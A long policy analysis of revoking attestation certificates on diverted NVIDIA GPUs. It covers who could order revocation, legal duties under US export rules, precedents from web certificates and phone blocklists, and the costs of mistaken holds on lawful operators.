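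The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which underlies the export rules, includes a general power to issue orders to enforce it. A government lawyer might argue that this power covers an order to revoke. NVIDIA would probably challenge such an order in court, and it could reasonably argue that Congress should grant such an unusual power explicitly.

The best argument for giving BIS the decision is that the agency already decides who may have these chips. The main objection is that it is part of a government that also negotiates trade deals, so foreign buyers would have trouble telling an export-control decision from a political one.

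### A court order

A judge has no sales to protect and no trade deal to negotiate, and can demand evidence before ordering a revocation. US courts can already order companies to help carry out a warrant under the All Writs Act of 1789. The law is unsettled on how far this power extends to a company's signing key.

The closest case is the FBI's dispute with Apple. In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into a dead gunman's iPhone. The phone would run only software that Apple had signed, so the order depended on Apple's key. Apple objected that the government couldn't force it to write and sign code it considered dangerous. Two weeks later, a judge in Brooklyn refused a similar request about another phone. The FBI then got into the Californian phone without Apple's help and dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on the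 question.

A revocation would be much less of a burden than the software the FBI wanted, because NVIDIA already runs the service and would only have to change the status of 64 certificates. Courts have ordered something similar for websites. The operator of the .com registry has redirected addresses under US warrants, including one in 2012 that the gambling company Bodog had registered through a Canadian firm. NVIDIA could still argue that a court can't compel it to sign a statement it disagrees with, since by revoking a certificate it would be telling relying parties not to trust a genuine chip.

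The main weakness of courts is that they are slow. Each extra ten days of proceedings allows another 640 GPU-days of trusted use of the 64 GPUs. The hearing may also be one-sided, because the holder of smuggled chips is unlikely to appear and an innocent third-hand buyer may not know about it. Courts therefore seem better suited to confirming or lifting a hold than to imposing the first one.

### How sanctions reached Russia's web certificates

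Governments have already caused CAs to revoke certificates for political reasons, without taking over the CAs' signing keys. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, DigiCert, Sectigo and other CAs revoked certificates or refused to issue new ones for Russian entities, including sanctioned banks, according to Böck's *Russia creates certificate authority in response to sanctions*. The revoked certificates were accurate and their keys were safe, as would be the case for a smuggled GPU.

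Russia set up its own state CA that March. According to Digital Watch's *Russia creates its own TLS certificate authority to bypass sanctions*, only the Yandex and Atom browsers trusted it at first. Users of other browsers had to install the state's root certificate by hand. Many had good reason not to, because a browser that trusts the root will accept a certificate from the state for any website, including a foreign email service, so the state could use it to read private traffic. The banks mostly avoided the problem by moving to another foreign CA, GlobalSign.

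That worked for four years, until GlobalSign began revoking the certificates of sanctioned Russian companies on 13 June 2026. According to TechRadar's *Russian websites could soon be easy pickings for hackers* (2026), the first wave affected an estimated 15,000 to 20,000 domains and the second 310 domains across 44 companies. GlobalSign's Russian arm blamed new rules from the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body for web certificates. TechRadar reports that these rules made CAs screen applicants against US and European sanctions lists, including those of BIS.

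According to ServerNews' *Удостоверяющий центр GlobalSign начал отзыв EV-сертификатов у российских компаний, находящихся под санкциями* (2026), the certificate authority GlobalSign has a Japanese owner but is registered in Belgium. The Russian companies whose certificates it revoked were under EU sanctions. Governments decided whom to sanction, and GlobalSign then worked out which certificates to revoke and signed the revocations itself.

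The banks' next CA, HARICA in Greece, objected to this division of labour. According to Mediazona's *HTTPState* (2026), HARICA at first refused to revoke their certificates, saying it had checked only who controlled each domain and was not "the competent authority to make these legal attributions". On 27 July, Greece's supervisory body appeared to confirm that the certificates had nevertheless been revoked, and it passed the case to the national sanctions unit. A chipmaker could reasonably take HARICA's original position and ask BIS or a court to decide whether chips were diverted before it signs a revocation.

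Within days the banks had moved to TrustAsia, a Chinese CA, and at the start of August seven of them began using certificates from the Russian state. In November a Russian domain registrar said that GlobalSign was planning another wave of revocations, according to ПРАЙМ's *GlobalSign планирует новую волну отзыва сертификатов у российских сайтов* (2026).

Revocation caused these companies a lot of trouble but didn't put them out of business. Ukraine's foreign intelligence service, which has an interest in making the damage sound serious, estimated that a large company might spend 10 to 50 million rubles and up to six months reconfiguring its systems.

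### Could China certify the chips itself?

China could do much the same for NVIDIA's GPUs, and probably more easily than Russia did for websites. It wouldn't need NVIDIA's signing key or the private key inside any chip. A Chinese CA could proceed as follows:

1. It checks the GPU's certificate chain, which still shows that NVIDIA made the chip even if NVIDIA has since revoked the certificate.
2. It has the GPU sign a random number, as in attestation.
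3. It signs a new certificate for the same public key.

Chinese data centres would then set their verifiers to trust the new CA and ignore NVIDIA's revocations. Russia had to persuade millions of people to change their browsers, but China would need to persuade only the companies that run or rent large numbers of GPUs. Those companies would also have less to fear from the new root, because they could use it only to check GPUs.

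Even a national CA may be more effort than necessary, because a Chinese customer who doesn't mind that a GPU was smuggled can keep using NVIDIA's certificates and skip the revocation check. A national CA would be useful mainly to customers who want confidential computing and still need to know whether a chip's key has been stolen, since they would need a revocation list that included compromised chips but not diverted ones.

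A Chinese certificate wouldn't help with relying parties abroad. The medical software company in the earlier example would still follow NVIDIA's revocations and refuse to release its key. The certificate also wouldn't unlock a chip that required an operating licence, because the holder couldn't add a new licensing authority to the chip the way a person can add a new root certificate to a browser.

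### China's questions and other buyers' worries

China has already objected to the possibility of American control over chips it buys. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain and supply documents about alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip NVIDIA designed to meet US limits on sales to China. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American experts that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

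NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence of any. In the following weeks, news organisations reported that Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20. It is hard to tell from outside whether the regulator was sincerely worried, wanted to help Chinese chipmakers, or wanted leverage in trade talks.

Revocation may still worry a buyer who depends on foreign customers, even though it isn't a backdoor. If the US government could have a lawful cluster's certificates revoked, it could cut the cluster off from encrypted models, careful renters and much of the resale market without touching the hardware.

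Buyers in countries friendly to the United States have reason to worry about revocation too. The suspension of shipments to Southeast Asia affected honest companies as well as smugglers, and revocation would go further by reducing the value of chips those companies had already paid for. The US government has also mixed export controls with commerce, agreeing in August 2025 to license H20 sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue. A Malaysian or Emirati cloud company could reasonably wonder whether its certificates might become part of a tariff negotiation.

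A maker could publish narrow grounds for revocation. Its certificate policy could list diversion as a ground, specify what evidence is enough, and rule out revocation over debts, tariffs or the owner's nationality. This would take little effort and would improve on the present lack of stated grounds. But a new law could override a company's policy, so published grounds protect buyers from the maker more than from the maker's government.

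A public log would make abuse easier to see. Each entry could give the certificate's serial number, the reason for revocation and the body that made the finding, without naming the owner. Mathematical links between the entries would let outsiders detect deletions or changes. If verifiers ignored revocations that weren't in the log, a secret order to revoke would have no effect. But a log can't stop an unjustified revocation that the maker is willing to publish, so some buyers will want other parties to share the decision.

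### A panel with joint signatures

Joint signing, a safeguard for operating licences, could also apply to revocations, with a panel of companies or states as the signers. Makers already divide authority internally on a small scale. Intel's 2014 policy requires two people to be present for physical access to its signing equipment, and spreads sensitive tasks among staff so that misuse would require collusion. These rules guard against a rogue employee. An outside panel could also guard against a decision by Intel's management or an order from the US government, which the internal rules don't prevent.

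A panel of companies would have the technical knowledge, but its members might want to revoke a rival's chips. If most of the companies were American, the panel also wouldn't resolve the foreign objection. A panel of states would address that objection better, but it would bring diplomacy into each case.

Suppose each member independently approves a justified revocation 90% of the time and a mistaken one 10% of the time. The last column shows the results if two of the five members refuse every request for political reasons.

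| Approvals needed | Justified revocations that pass | Mistaken revocations that pass | Justified revocations that pass if two members always refuse |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One decision-maker, no panel | 90% | 10% | – |
| Three of five | 99% | 0.9% | 73% |
| Four of five | 92% | 0.05% | 0% |
| All five | 59% | 0.001% | 0% |

Requiring three of five members to agree looks best here, since it improves on a single decision-maker in both respects and still works fairly well with two hostile members. The real benefit would be smaller, because the members would all read much the same evidence and a false inspection report could mislead them all.

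For a panel to have any control over revocations, verifiers would have to require its signatures as well as NVIDIA's. If they accepted NVIDIA's signature alone, the US government could order NVIDIA to sign without the panel's approval, even if NVIDIA had promised to wait for it. A cautious customer might still refuse any chip that NVIDIA had publicly disowned, whatever the panel decided.

The panel's slowness matters less if it doesn't have to act first. The maker could place chips on hold by itself for 30 days. After that, verifiers would disregard the hold unless three of the panel's five members had confirmed it. The 64 GPUs would still go on hold on day 70, and the panel would have until day 100 to examine the inspector's report and hear from the Malaysian firm. This seems the most promising arrangement for chips sold to many countries, because the maker could still act quickly, and a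 government that wanted to use revocation as a trade weapon would need the agreement of others to make it last more than 30 days.

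## Who is legally bound to check before selling, servicing or using a chip

Revoking a chip's certificate works only if someone checks whether it has been revoked, and no known law requires anyone to do so. US export law addresses the problem indirectly. It forbids people to deal in a chip they know was diverted, and a rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires data centres to find out who owns their customers. Congress may soon also require exporters to verify where their chips are.

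### General Prohibition Ten

The US Export Administration Regulations contain ten general prohibitions. Most concern the export itself, such as sending an H100 to China without a licence. The tenth, at 15 CFR 736.2(b)(10), also applies to people who handle the item afterwards. It prohibits selling, buying, financing, storing, transporting, using or servicing an item with knowledge that someone has violated the regulations in connection with it, or is about to.

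NVIDIA's advanced GPUs remain subject to US export rules wherever they are, so in principle the prohibition applies to a reseller in Singapore or a laboratory in Shenzhen as much as to a repair shop in Texas. BIS relied on the same prohibition in 2022 when it warned companies against refuelling or repairing the aircraft on its list.

| Party | Act that the prohibition covers | What it may not do if it knows the 64 GPUs were diverted |
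|---|---|---|
| Reseller | Buying and selling | Buy them or pass them on |
| Lender | Financing | Lend money for their purchase |
| Repair shop or maker | Servicing | Repair them |
| Hosting firm | Storing, and probably servicing | Keep them in its racks |
| Cloud | Using | Run them |
| Renter | Probably using | Send them work |

How the prohibition applies to GPU rentals is uncertain, because it is older than the rental business and nobody seems to have tested it there. It is also hard on an innocent owner who later learns that the GPUs were diverted, since it covers using, selling and even storing them. The owner can ask BIS for permission to do something the prohibition would otherwise bar.

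The regulations define "knowledge" to include both certainty that something is true and awareness of a high probability that it is. BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded or wilfully avoided facts.

### Would a revocation entry give someone knowledge?

Suppose the maker's public list includes the 64 certificates, and BIS accuses a dealer in used GPUs of knowingly selling one of them. If the list is the only evidence, BIS has to establish four things:

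1. The dealer read the entry.
2. The dealer understood that it referred to this GPU.
3. The entry made it highly probable that someone had broken the export rules in connection with the GPU.
4. The dealer sold the GPU after learning this.

Publishing a revocation list doesn't prove that the dealer read it. US law treats a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, as notice to everyone it affects, but a company's revocation list has no such status. The dealer's own records would be better evidence for BIS. If the dealer ran a verifier and saved a result showing "revoked", that file would be good evidence that the dealer had seen the chip's status.

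It would also link the entry to the GPU. Without that link, someone could read the whole list of certificates and still not know that it included the one for the GPU on the shelf.

The weakest premise is that the entry makes a violation highly probable, because the maker might have revoked the certificate over a stolen key. Suppose a list has 1,000 entries for GPUs, 300 of them for suspected diversion, and the maker is right about 90% of those. Someone who sees only "revoked" should then put the chance of diversion at 270 in 1,000, or 27%. If the maker published its reason for each entry, the chance would be 90% for entries that named diversion. The regulations don't set a percentage for high probability, but 90% would easily qualify, while 27% probably would not.

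A finding by BIS would carry more weight than the maker's. In May 2025 the agency told companies that making Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips had probably involved violations of US rules, and that anyone using them without authorisation risked breaching General Prohibition Ten. After that guidance, a company would have trouble arguing that it did not know of the likely violations. BIS could publish similar guidance identifying each diverted GPU.

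The order of events is usually easy to prove. A dealer who sold the GPU on day 60 can't have learned of the diversion from a hold placed on day 70. But use continues after a purchase, so a cloud provider that bought the servers innocently on day 30 could break the law by running them on day 76 if it learned on day 75 that the maker had revoked them for diversion.

Someone who sees a revocation that gives diversion as the reason, and who knows it applies to the GPU in front of them, probably has knowledge of the diversion. A revocation marked only "revoked" is better understood as a reason to ask questions. No court is known to have ruled on either situation.

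### Is it a defence not to look?

Under BIS's guidance, exporters must inquire when there are warning signs, or "red flags". Without red flags or an express requirement, they have no general duty to verify what a customer tells them. BIS also tells companies not to "self-blind", and warns that a policy of avoiding bad news usually makes a penalty worse.

The US Supreme Court set a similar test in a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*. It held that a person is wilfully blind only if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A university that buys servers from an established distributor at a normal price, and has never heard of revocation lists, meets neither condition. A reseller plausibly meets both if it is offered 64 GPUs for cash with half the labels missing and then turns off the revocation check in its verifier.

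For chips, the red flags mostly concern the customer. Coalfire's *Cyber Risk Advisory*, a summary by a cybersecurity company, lists one from BIS's earlier guidance, which is that the customer had received no advanced chips before October 2022. The first broad controls on sales to China began that month, so a buyer that appeared afterwards may be a front. Without a new law, BIS could add two more red flags, a revoked certificate and a seller's refusal to let the buyer run an attestation. Buyers who saw either would have to ask for an explanation.

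Until then, the knowledge test gives a worried company a reason not to check the list. A cloud that checks, finds a hold for diversion and keeps running the GPUs is in a worse legal position than one that had no suspicions and never checked. The maximum civil fine is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, which comes to $5 million on servers worth $2.5 million. By the earlier calculation, which weighed the cost of giving up the GPUs against the risk of discovery, a fine of twice their value makes checking worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is above one in three. Epoch AI's central estimate of that chance is about one in four. Several violations could bring several fines, and criminal penalties are much heavier, but a cloud that can show it honestly didn't know may face no penalty under this prohibition.

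An express duty to check would change this, because failing to check would itself be a violation. Strict liability can have a similar effect. Exporters routinely screen customers against the Entity List because BIS can fine them for an unlicensed shipment to a listed company even if they didn't know it was listed.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 could often lawfully rent one abroad. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The bureau's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), narrows that position considerably. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips when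 the supplier has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

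| Chip | Approximate TPP | Number that reaches the threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| A100 | 5,000 | 2,400 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 330 |

If the 64 missing GPUs are H100s, they total about 1 million TPP. Their holder could rent all of them to one Chinese company and reach only about 8% of the threshold. The rule targets clusters that could train advanced models and leaves smaller ones to the older controls. An operator can't avoid it simply by splitting a large cluster among several buildings, because BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities that share resources and balance work as a unified whole.

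The rule also covers chips whose use changes after they arrive. Suppose a Malaysian data centre lawfully imports 2,000 H100s for local customers, and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a firm with a Chinese parent. Those 1,000 chips total 15.8 million TPP, so the data centre needs a licence although no chip has moved. It would need one even if it had bought the chips second-hand and played no part in the original export. Data centres that provided this much computing power before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

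The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction.

Some of this may change. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's account of the legal status of earlier rentals "significant but contestable".

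### Where a status check would fit

BIS requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by people in the countries of concern. This due diligence is meant to identify who will use the chips, whereas a revocation check determines whether particular chips are where the export rules allow them to be.

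A data centre could pass a check on its customers' ownership and fail a check on its chips' certificates, or the reverse. Lawfully imported GPUs rented to a company with a hidden Chinese parent would have good certificates. Smuggled GPUs rented to a Malaysian hospital would raise no concern about the customer, but a hold on their certificates would still be a warning. An operator that checks only its customers' ownership could therefore host diverted chips in good faith.

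The check would fit most easily into export licences. An applicant could supply the device certificates of the chips it wants to export, and BIS could require each later owner to check them before any transfer or change of use. BIS has already written conditions that reach beyond the first buyer. When it began reviewing exports of certain chips to China case by case, it required recipients to screen their own customers as a condition of approval, to stop prohibited parties from using the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). A similar condition could require a Malaysian data centre to check its GPUs every day and report any that the maker had revoked.

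This would create a legal duty that is easy to meet, since the data centre would only have to run a verifier and keep the results. But like any licence condition, it would bind only companies that apply for licences.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Export licence holders would have to report promptly if they received credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user, or had been the target of tampering. The bill also required the department to study further measures, including ways "to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which was the closest it came to disabling them. It didn't mention revoking certificates or require cloud providers, repair shops or buyers to check anything.

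The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. Its main requirement, as quoted by Rehman, gives Commerce up to a year to have exported chips "secured by a chip security mechanism". The mechanism must, "to the maximum extent practicable", allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and Commerce chooses which kinds to accept. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that audits need only be "periodic". She prefers random visits because an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence.

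A regular attestation might qualify as a mechanism under this definition, particularly if the maker combined it with a location test. Revocation alone probably wouldn't qualify, because it records a conclusion that a chip was diverted but doesn't help anyone reach that conclusion. The Act would mainly help a revocation scheme by speeding up detection. If exporters had to report a missing server promptly, the maker might hear about the 64 GPUs well before day 60. Relying parties would still be free to ignore the hold.

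### Can the industry do it?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to the magazine's questions.

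Foster wants the bill to pass, and he is reporting a private conversation second-hand. But NVIDIA's new Fleet Intelligence requirement weakens any claim that location checks are infeasible, since the tool reportedly estimates where a server is. The association may still have a point about makers with less developed systems, and about how well any method would work against a holder trying to deceive it.

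### Where the bill stands

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the Act and two other chip measures to the annual defence authorisation bill, a plan Beijing denounced (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure is much more likely to pass as part of that bill than alone. The revelations about NVIDIA's chief executive in November gave the plan new momentum. On 3 December the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the measures would pass (Marketplace, 2026, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*).

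That same day Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add all three bills. His was the last approval the leaders needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The version of the Chip Security Act that Faisal describes would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The AI Overwatch Act, another of the three, also addresses Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad.

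The Chip Security Act did not yet bind anyone on 8 December, the date of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, and the president had to sign it.

### How operators block stolen phones

Mobile phones are a precedent for mandatory checks. Each phone has a 15-digit identity number, which it sends to the operator when it joins a network. Operators check the number against a blocklist of lost and stolen phones and refuse service if it is listed. In India, the telecommunications department runs a central register, and operators must block the phones on it. British operators share a blocklist under a voluntary agreement that covers all the main networks.

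Blocking stolen phones has some clear advantages over revoking chips. A phone is of limited use without a network, a country has only a few operators, and a regulator can penalise any that don't cooperate. A GPU in a closed cluster needs no such outside service. But a phone's identity is weaker than a chip's, because a thief with the right equipment can often change the phone's identifying number. Britain made this a crime in 2002, with a maximum sentence of five years.

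By December 2025 the department had reported blocking about 4.2 million phones through India's register and tracing about 2.6 million, and the police had recovered more than 700,000. Tracing is possible because an operator can notice when someone puts a new SIM card into a blocked phone. These figures don't show whether the register has reduced theft, but they suggest that a compulsory check is useful for finding devices as well as for refusing them service.

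Blocking stolen phones hasn't been enough to stop phone theft in London. Police recorded about 29,000 phone thefts there in 2020 and about 80,000 in 2024. The pandemic kept the first figure low, but the British blocklist had been running for almost two decades by then. The Metropolitan Police told MPs in 2025 that about three-quarters of stolen phones went abroad, with 28% ending up in China or Hong Kong. Many networks there don't use the shared international blocklist, so a phone blocked in Britain can still work normally. If a stolen phone would fetch £300 in Britain and £240 in Shenzhen after shipping, even a perfect British blocklist would cost the thief only £60.

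Apple's Activation Lock, which works in every country, seems to have had a larger effect. Introduced in September 2013, it stops anyone from reactivating a stolen iPhone without the owner's password. A 2014 report from New York's attorney general found that, between the six months before its introduction and the six months after, iPhone robberies fell by 38% in San Francisco and thefts of Apple devices fell by 24% in London. In New York, robberies involving Apple products fell by 19% in early 2014, while thefts of Samsung phones, which then had no comparable lock, rose by more than 40%. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and some thieves probably just switched brands, but the rise in Samsung thefts makes a general fall in crime an unlikely explanation. Activation Lock is more like an operating licence than a revocation list, because it stops the device itself from working.

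The leak would be worse with GPUs. A stolen phone usually starts out in a country that blocks it, while smugglers buy GPUs intending to send them to China. Chinese data centres might even face legal penalties for refusing a revoked chip. After BIS published its guidance on Huawei's chips, China's commerce ministry warned that anyone who helped implement it could be breaking Chinese anti-sanctions law.

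Malaysia and Singapore could require their data centres to check whether chips have been revoked, but that wouldn't catch most chips on their way to China, because the maker normally hasn't revoked them by the time they pass through. The requirement would work better on diverted chips that stay in the region and serve Chinese customers remotely, or that come back years later for resale.

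## What happens when a lawful operator's chips are revoked by mistake

If data centres had to refuse revoked chips, a hospital or university whose chips the maker had listed by mistake would be cut off just like a smuggler. Revocation might even harm a lawful operator more, because its customers are more likely to check the list. Any revocation scheme therefore needs a way to find mistakes, correct them quickly and decide who pays for them.

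### How a lawful operator's chip gets flagged

| Error | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong serial number | A clerk mistypes one digit and puts a stranger's GPU on hold | The maker's production and shipping records |
| Unrecorded resale or repair | A workshop moves a GPU into another customer's server | Invoices and repair logs |
| Misread location | A lawful server in Penang appears to be abroad | An inspection |
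| Diversion by a previous owner | A university buys smuggled servers in good faith | Nothing about the chip, only evidence of what the buyer knew |
| Technical fault | A sound GPU fails attestation | A software update or a second diagnosis |

Clerical errors are the easiest to correct. BIS makes them in its own lists, and one of its rules corrected the addresses of two parties on the Entity List. A wrong certificate number could do more damage than a wrong address, because a verifier would refuse the chip automatically.

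A chip maker can get a chip's location wrong by misreading a timing test. A slow reply doesn't show that a server is far away, because a congested network also causes delays. A maker that treated slow replies as evidence of smuggling would flag honest operators with poor connections.

In the fourth case, the maker is right about the chip, but the present owner has done nothing wrong. Better records can't solve that problem, so this case needs different treatment from the others.

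### A memory repair that looked like tampering

NVIDIA has documented a technical false alarm in its Hopper GPUs. When one of these chips has a faulty memory channel, NVIDIA's diagnostic process can permanently turn the channel off by setting fuses inside the chip. The GPU then works normally, and the customer doesn't have to send it back.

However, the repair changes the physical measurements that a verifier compares with its reference values. Drivers older than r550.127.05 didn't recognise the change as legitimate, so repaired GPUs failed attestation with a message about mismatched measurements. NVIDIA lists five affected driver versions and tells operators to upgrade. It suggests that operators who haven't yet upgraded show its advisory to their security teams as evidence that nobody has broken in.

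NVIDIA had not revoked these GPUs. Their certificates could still be valid, and the current results format reports a failed measurement separately from a revoked certificate. But a relying party that read only the overall result would have refused them. If NVIDIA had automatically put every GPU that failed attestation on hold, it would have penalised customers for a repair NVIDIA itself had designed.

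Repeating the test wouldn't have exposed the error, because a repaired GPU with an old driver would fail every time. A maker needs a different kind of evidence, such as a repair log, before concluding that a failed check means tampering or diversion.

### Why a fifth of flagged chips could be lawful

Even an accurate system can flag many lawful chips, because most chips are lawful. Suppose a maker has sold 1,000,000 chips and 2% of them have been diverted. If its system flags 90% of the diverted chips and 0.5% of the lawful ones, it flags 18,000 of the 20,000 diverted chips and 4,900 of the 980,000 lawful ones, so about 21% of the flagged chips are lawful.

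These figures are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them:

| Scenario | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Lawful share of flagged chips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting values | 18,000 | 4,900 | 21% |
| Only 0.5% of chips diverted | 4,500 | 4,975 | 53% |
| System flags only 25% of diverted chips | 5,000 | 4,900 | 49% |
| System flags only 0.1% of lawful chips | 18,000 | 980 | 5% |

The third row uses Epoch AI's middle guess for the share of diversion that anyone detects. At that rate, a flag alone would be right only slightly more than half the time.

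A second, independent check can greatly reduce mistaken revocations. Suppose the maker asks the holder of every flagged chip for evidence. If 90% of the lawful holders clear themselves and 5% of the smugglers bluff successfully, 490 lawful and 17,100 diverted chips remain under suspicion, and the lawful share falls from 21% to about 3%. This is the main statistical argument for placing a hold first and revoking permanently only after hearing from the operator.

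The wrong flags would probably be concentrated in certain companies and regions. One bad entry in a shipping record could affect hundreds of one company's GPUs. Operators in places that investigators watch closely would also face more checks, and so more mistakes. Rudometkin, the sales executive whose company has a hub in Malaysia, told Martin he feared the new US export rules could end up "vilifying an entire region".

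### What two idle weeks cost

Suppose a mistaken hold leaves 1,000 GPUs idle for 14 days. At $3 per GPU-hour, the operator loses about $1 million in rental income (1,000 GPUs × 14 days × 24 hours × $3).

Current market prices imply a similar loss. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), smaller cloud companies were renting out H100s for $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The loss would be about $920,000 at the first price and $1.2 million at the second. An updated version of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists Amazon's price as $47.757 an hour for a server with eight H100s, or $5.97 per GPU. At that price the loss would be $2 million.

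A hold on one GPU can also idle the seven others in its server. Large clouds rent H100s only as whole eight-GPU servers, according to gpu-cost.pages.dev's *Cheapest H100 rental per hour* (2026). A customer who requires every GPU to pass attestation will refuse the whole server, and a program written for eight GPUs may not run on seven. If the 1,000 held GPUs filled 125 servers, no others would be idle, but if they were scattered one to a server, 8,000 GPUs would be idle and the loss at $2.74 an hour would be $7.4 million. The operator could reduce the loss by moving the held GPUs into the same servers, but that would take skilled work and more downtime.

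All these figures assume that the GPUs earn nothing while on hold. In practice the operator could rent them to customers who don't check certificates, or use them for its own work. A cloud that specialises in confidential computing would come closest to losing the full amount, since its customers are the most likely to insist on a valid certificate.

### DigiCert's mass revocation of July 2024

Web CAs have already revoked certificates whose owners did nothing wrong. To check that a customer controlled a web domain, DigiCert sometimes had them add a random value to the domain's public records. In July 2024 it found that it had left out the required underscore before that value. Industry rules required DigiCert to revoke every affected certificate within 24 hours. Its incident report, *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), lists a total of 83,267 website certificates.

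DigiCert notified customers at 22:36 UTC on 29 July. Many didn't see the message in time. Some mistook the email for phishing, and others never logged in to the account page where DigiCert had posted a banner. Most of those who did see it couldn't replace their certificates within a day. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned in *DigiCert Certificate Revocations* (CISA, 2024) that websites and other services might be temporarily disrupted.

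One customer, Alegeus Technologies, asked a federal court in Utah for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant for a short time without hearing the other side. Alegeus argued that millions of people would have trouble accessing their healthcare accounts, that DigiCert had caused the problem, and that a week's delay would not harm DigiCert. The judge granted the order less than four hours before the deadline.

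*Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (CA/B Forum, 2025), a presentation to the web certificate industry body, sets out what the judge may not have heard. The industry's rules require customers to accept that a CA can revoke a certificate immediately when the rules demand it, and the court didn't have all the contract documents. Alegeus had called the deadline "self-imposed", although the industry's rules set it.

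DigiCert was already discussing a delay with browser makers because some customers ran critical infrastructure. About an hour after the court order, it decided to take up to five days. In a notice to customers, DigiCert (2024) offered extra time only in "exceptional circumstances". So many customers applied that its staff couldn't judge the requests, and on 1 August it extended the delay to everyone who hadn't finished. It revoked the last of the website certificates on 3 August.

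The order covered 72 certificates, according to *Mitigations needed for legal action imposing delayed revocation* (Palmer, 2025). DigiCert and Alegeus agreed to drop the order, and DigiCert revoked those certificates at about the same time as the rest. The order therefore stopped DigiCert from meeting the original deadline for Alegeus's certificates, but there is no public sign that it caused further delay.

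A chipmaker could face the same problem on a smaller scale. If it flagged 22,900 chips at once without staff ready to review the replies, it would have to either keep lawful operators on hold or lift the hold for everyone.

### What such a delay costs security

On the web, a certificate that a CA issued without a proper check might belong to an impostor, and delaying revocation gives the impostor more time. Palmer worried that badly prepared customers would use court orders to avoid revocation. He suggested setting deadlines too short for anyone to reach a court, or having browsers automatically remove any CA that revoked late. The threat of removal would be serious. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) notes that Google had announced only weeks earlier that Chrome would remove another CA, Entrust, many of whose failures involved late revocation.

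Roman Fischer objected in the same discussion that it would be unethical to make people choose between obeying a court and keeping their business. Others doubted that more time would solve the problem. A contributor to *Lawyers, (no) Guns, and Money and the CA system* argued that looser deadlines would reduce the number of reported incidents without making anyone safer.

If someone has stolen a chip's private key, the maker should revoke the chip's identity immediately, before explaining why. The thief could use the key to make an ordinary computer pass as a secure GPU and collect patient records or model weights.

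Revoking a diverted chip is less urgent, because the chip is a genuine GPU and its key is normally still secret. If a delay like DigiCert's gave the holder of the 64 missing GPUs four more days of trusted use, they would gain 256 GPU-days, worth about $17,000 in rent at $2.74 per GPU-hour. In a closed cluster the delay would make no difference. The maker can therefore give a suspected diverter a warning, but it should be short, because a smuggler could use the time to sell the chips to someone who doesn't know about the hold.

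### A fair procedure

No chipmaker is known to have published a procedure for suspected diversion. A reasonable one might have six steps:

1. **Check the records.** Two employees separately compare the certificate numbers with the shipping, resale and repair records.
2. **Give notice.** The maker tells the operator which chips it suspects, why, and how to reply. It uses email, telephone and the operator's account page, and normally waits two days before acting.
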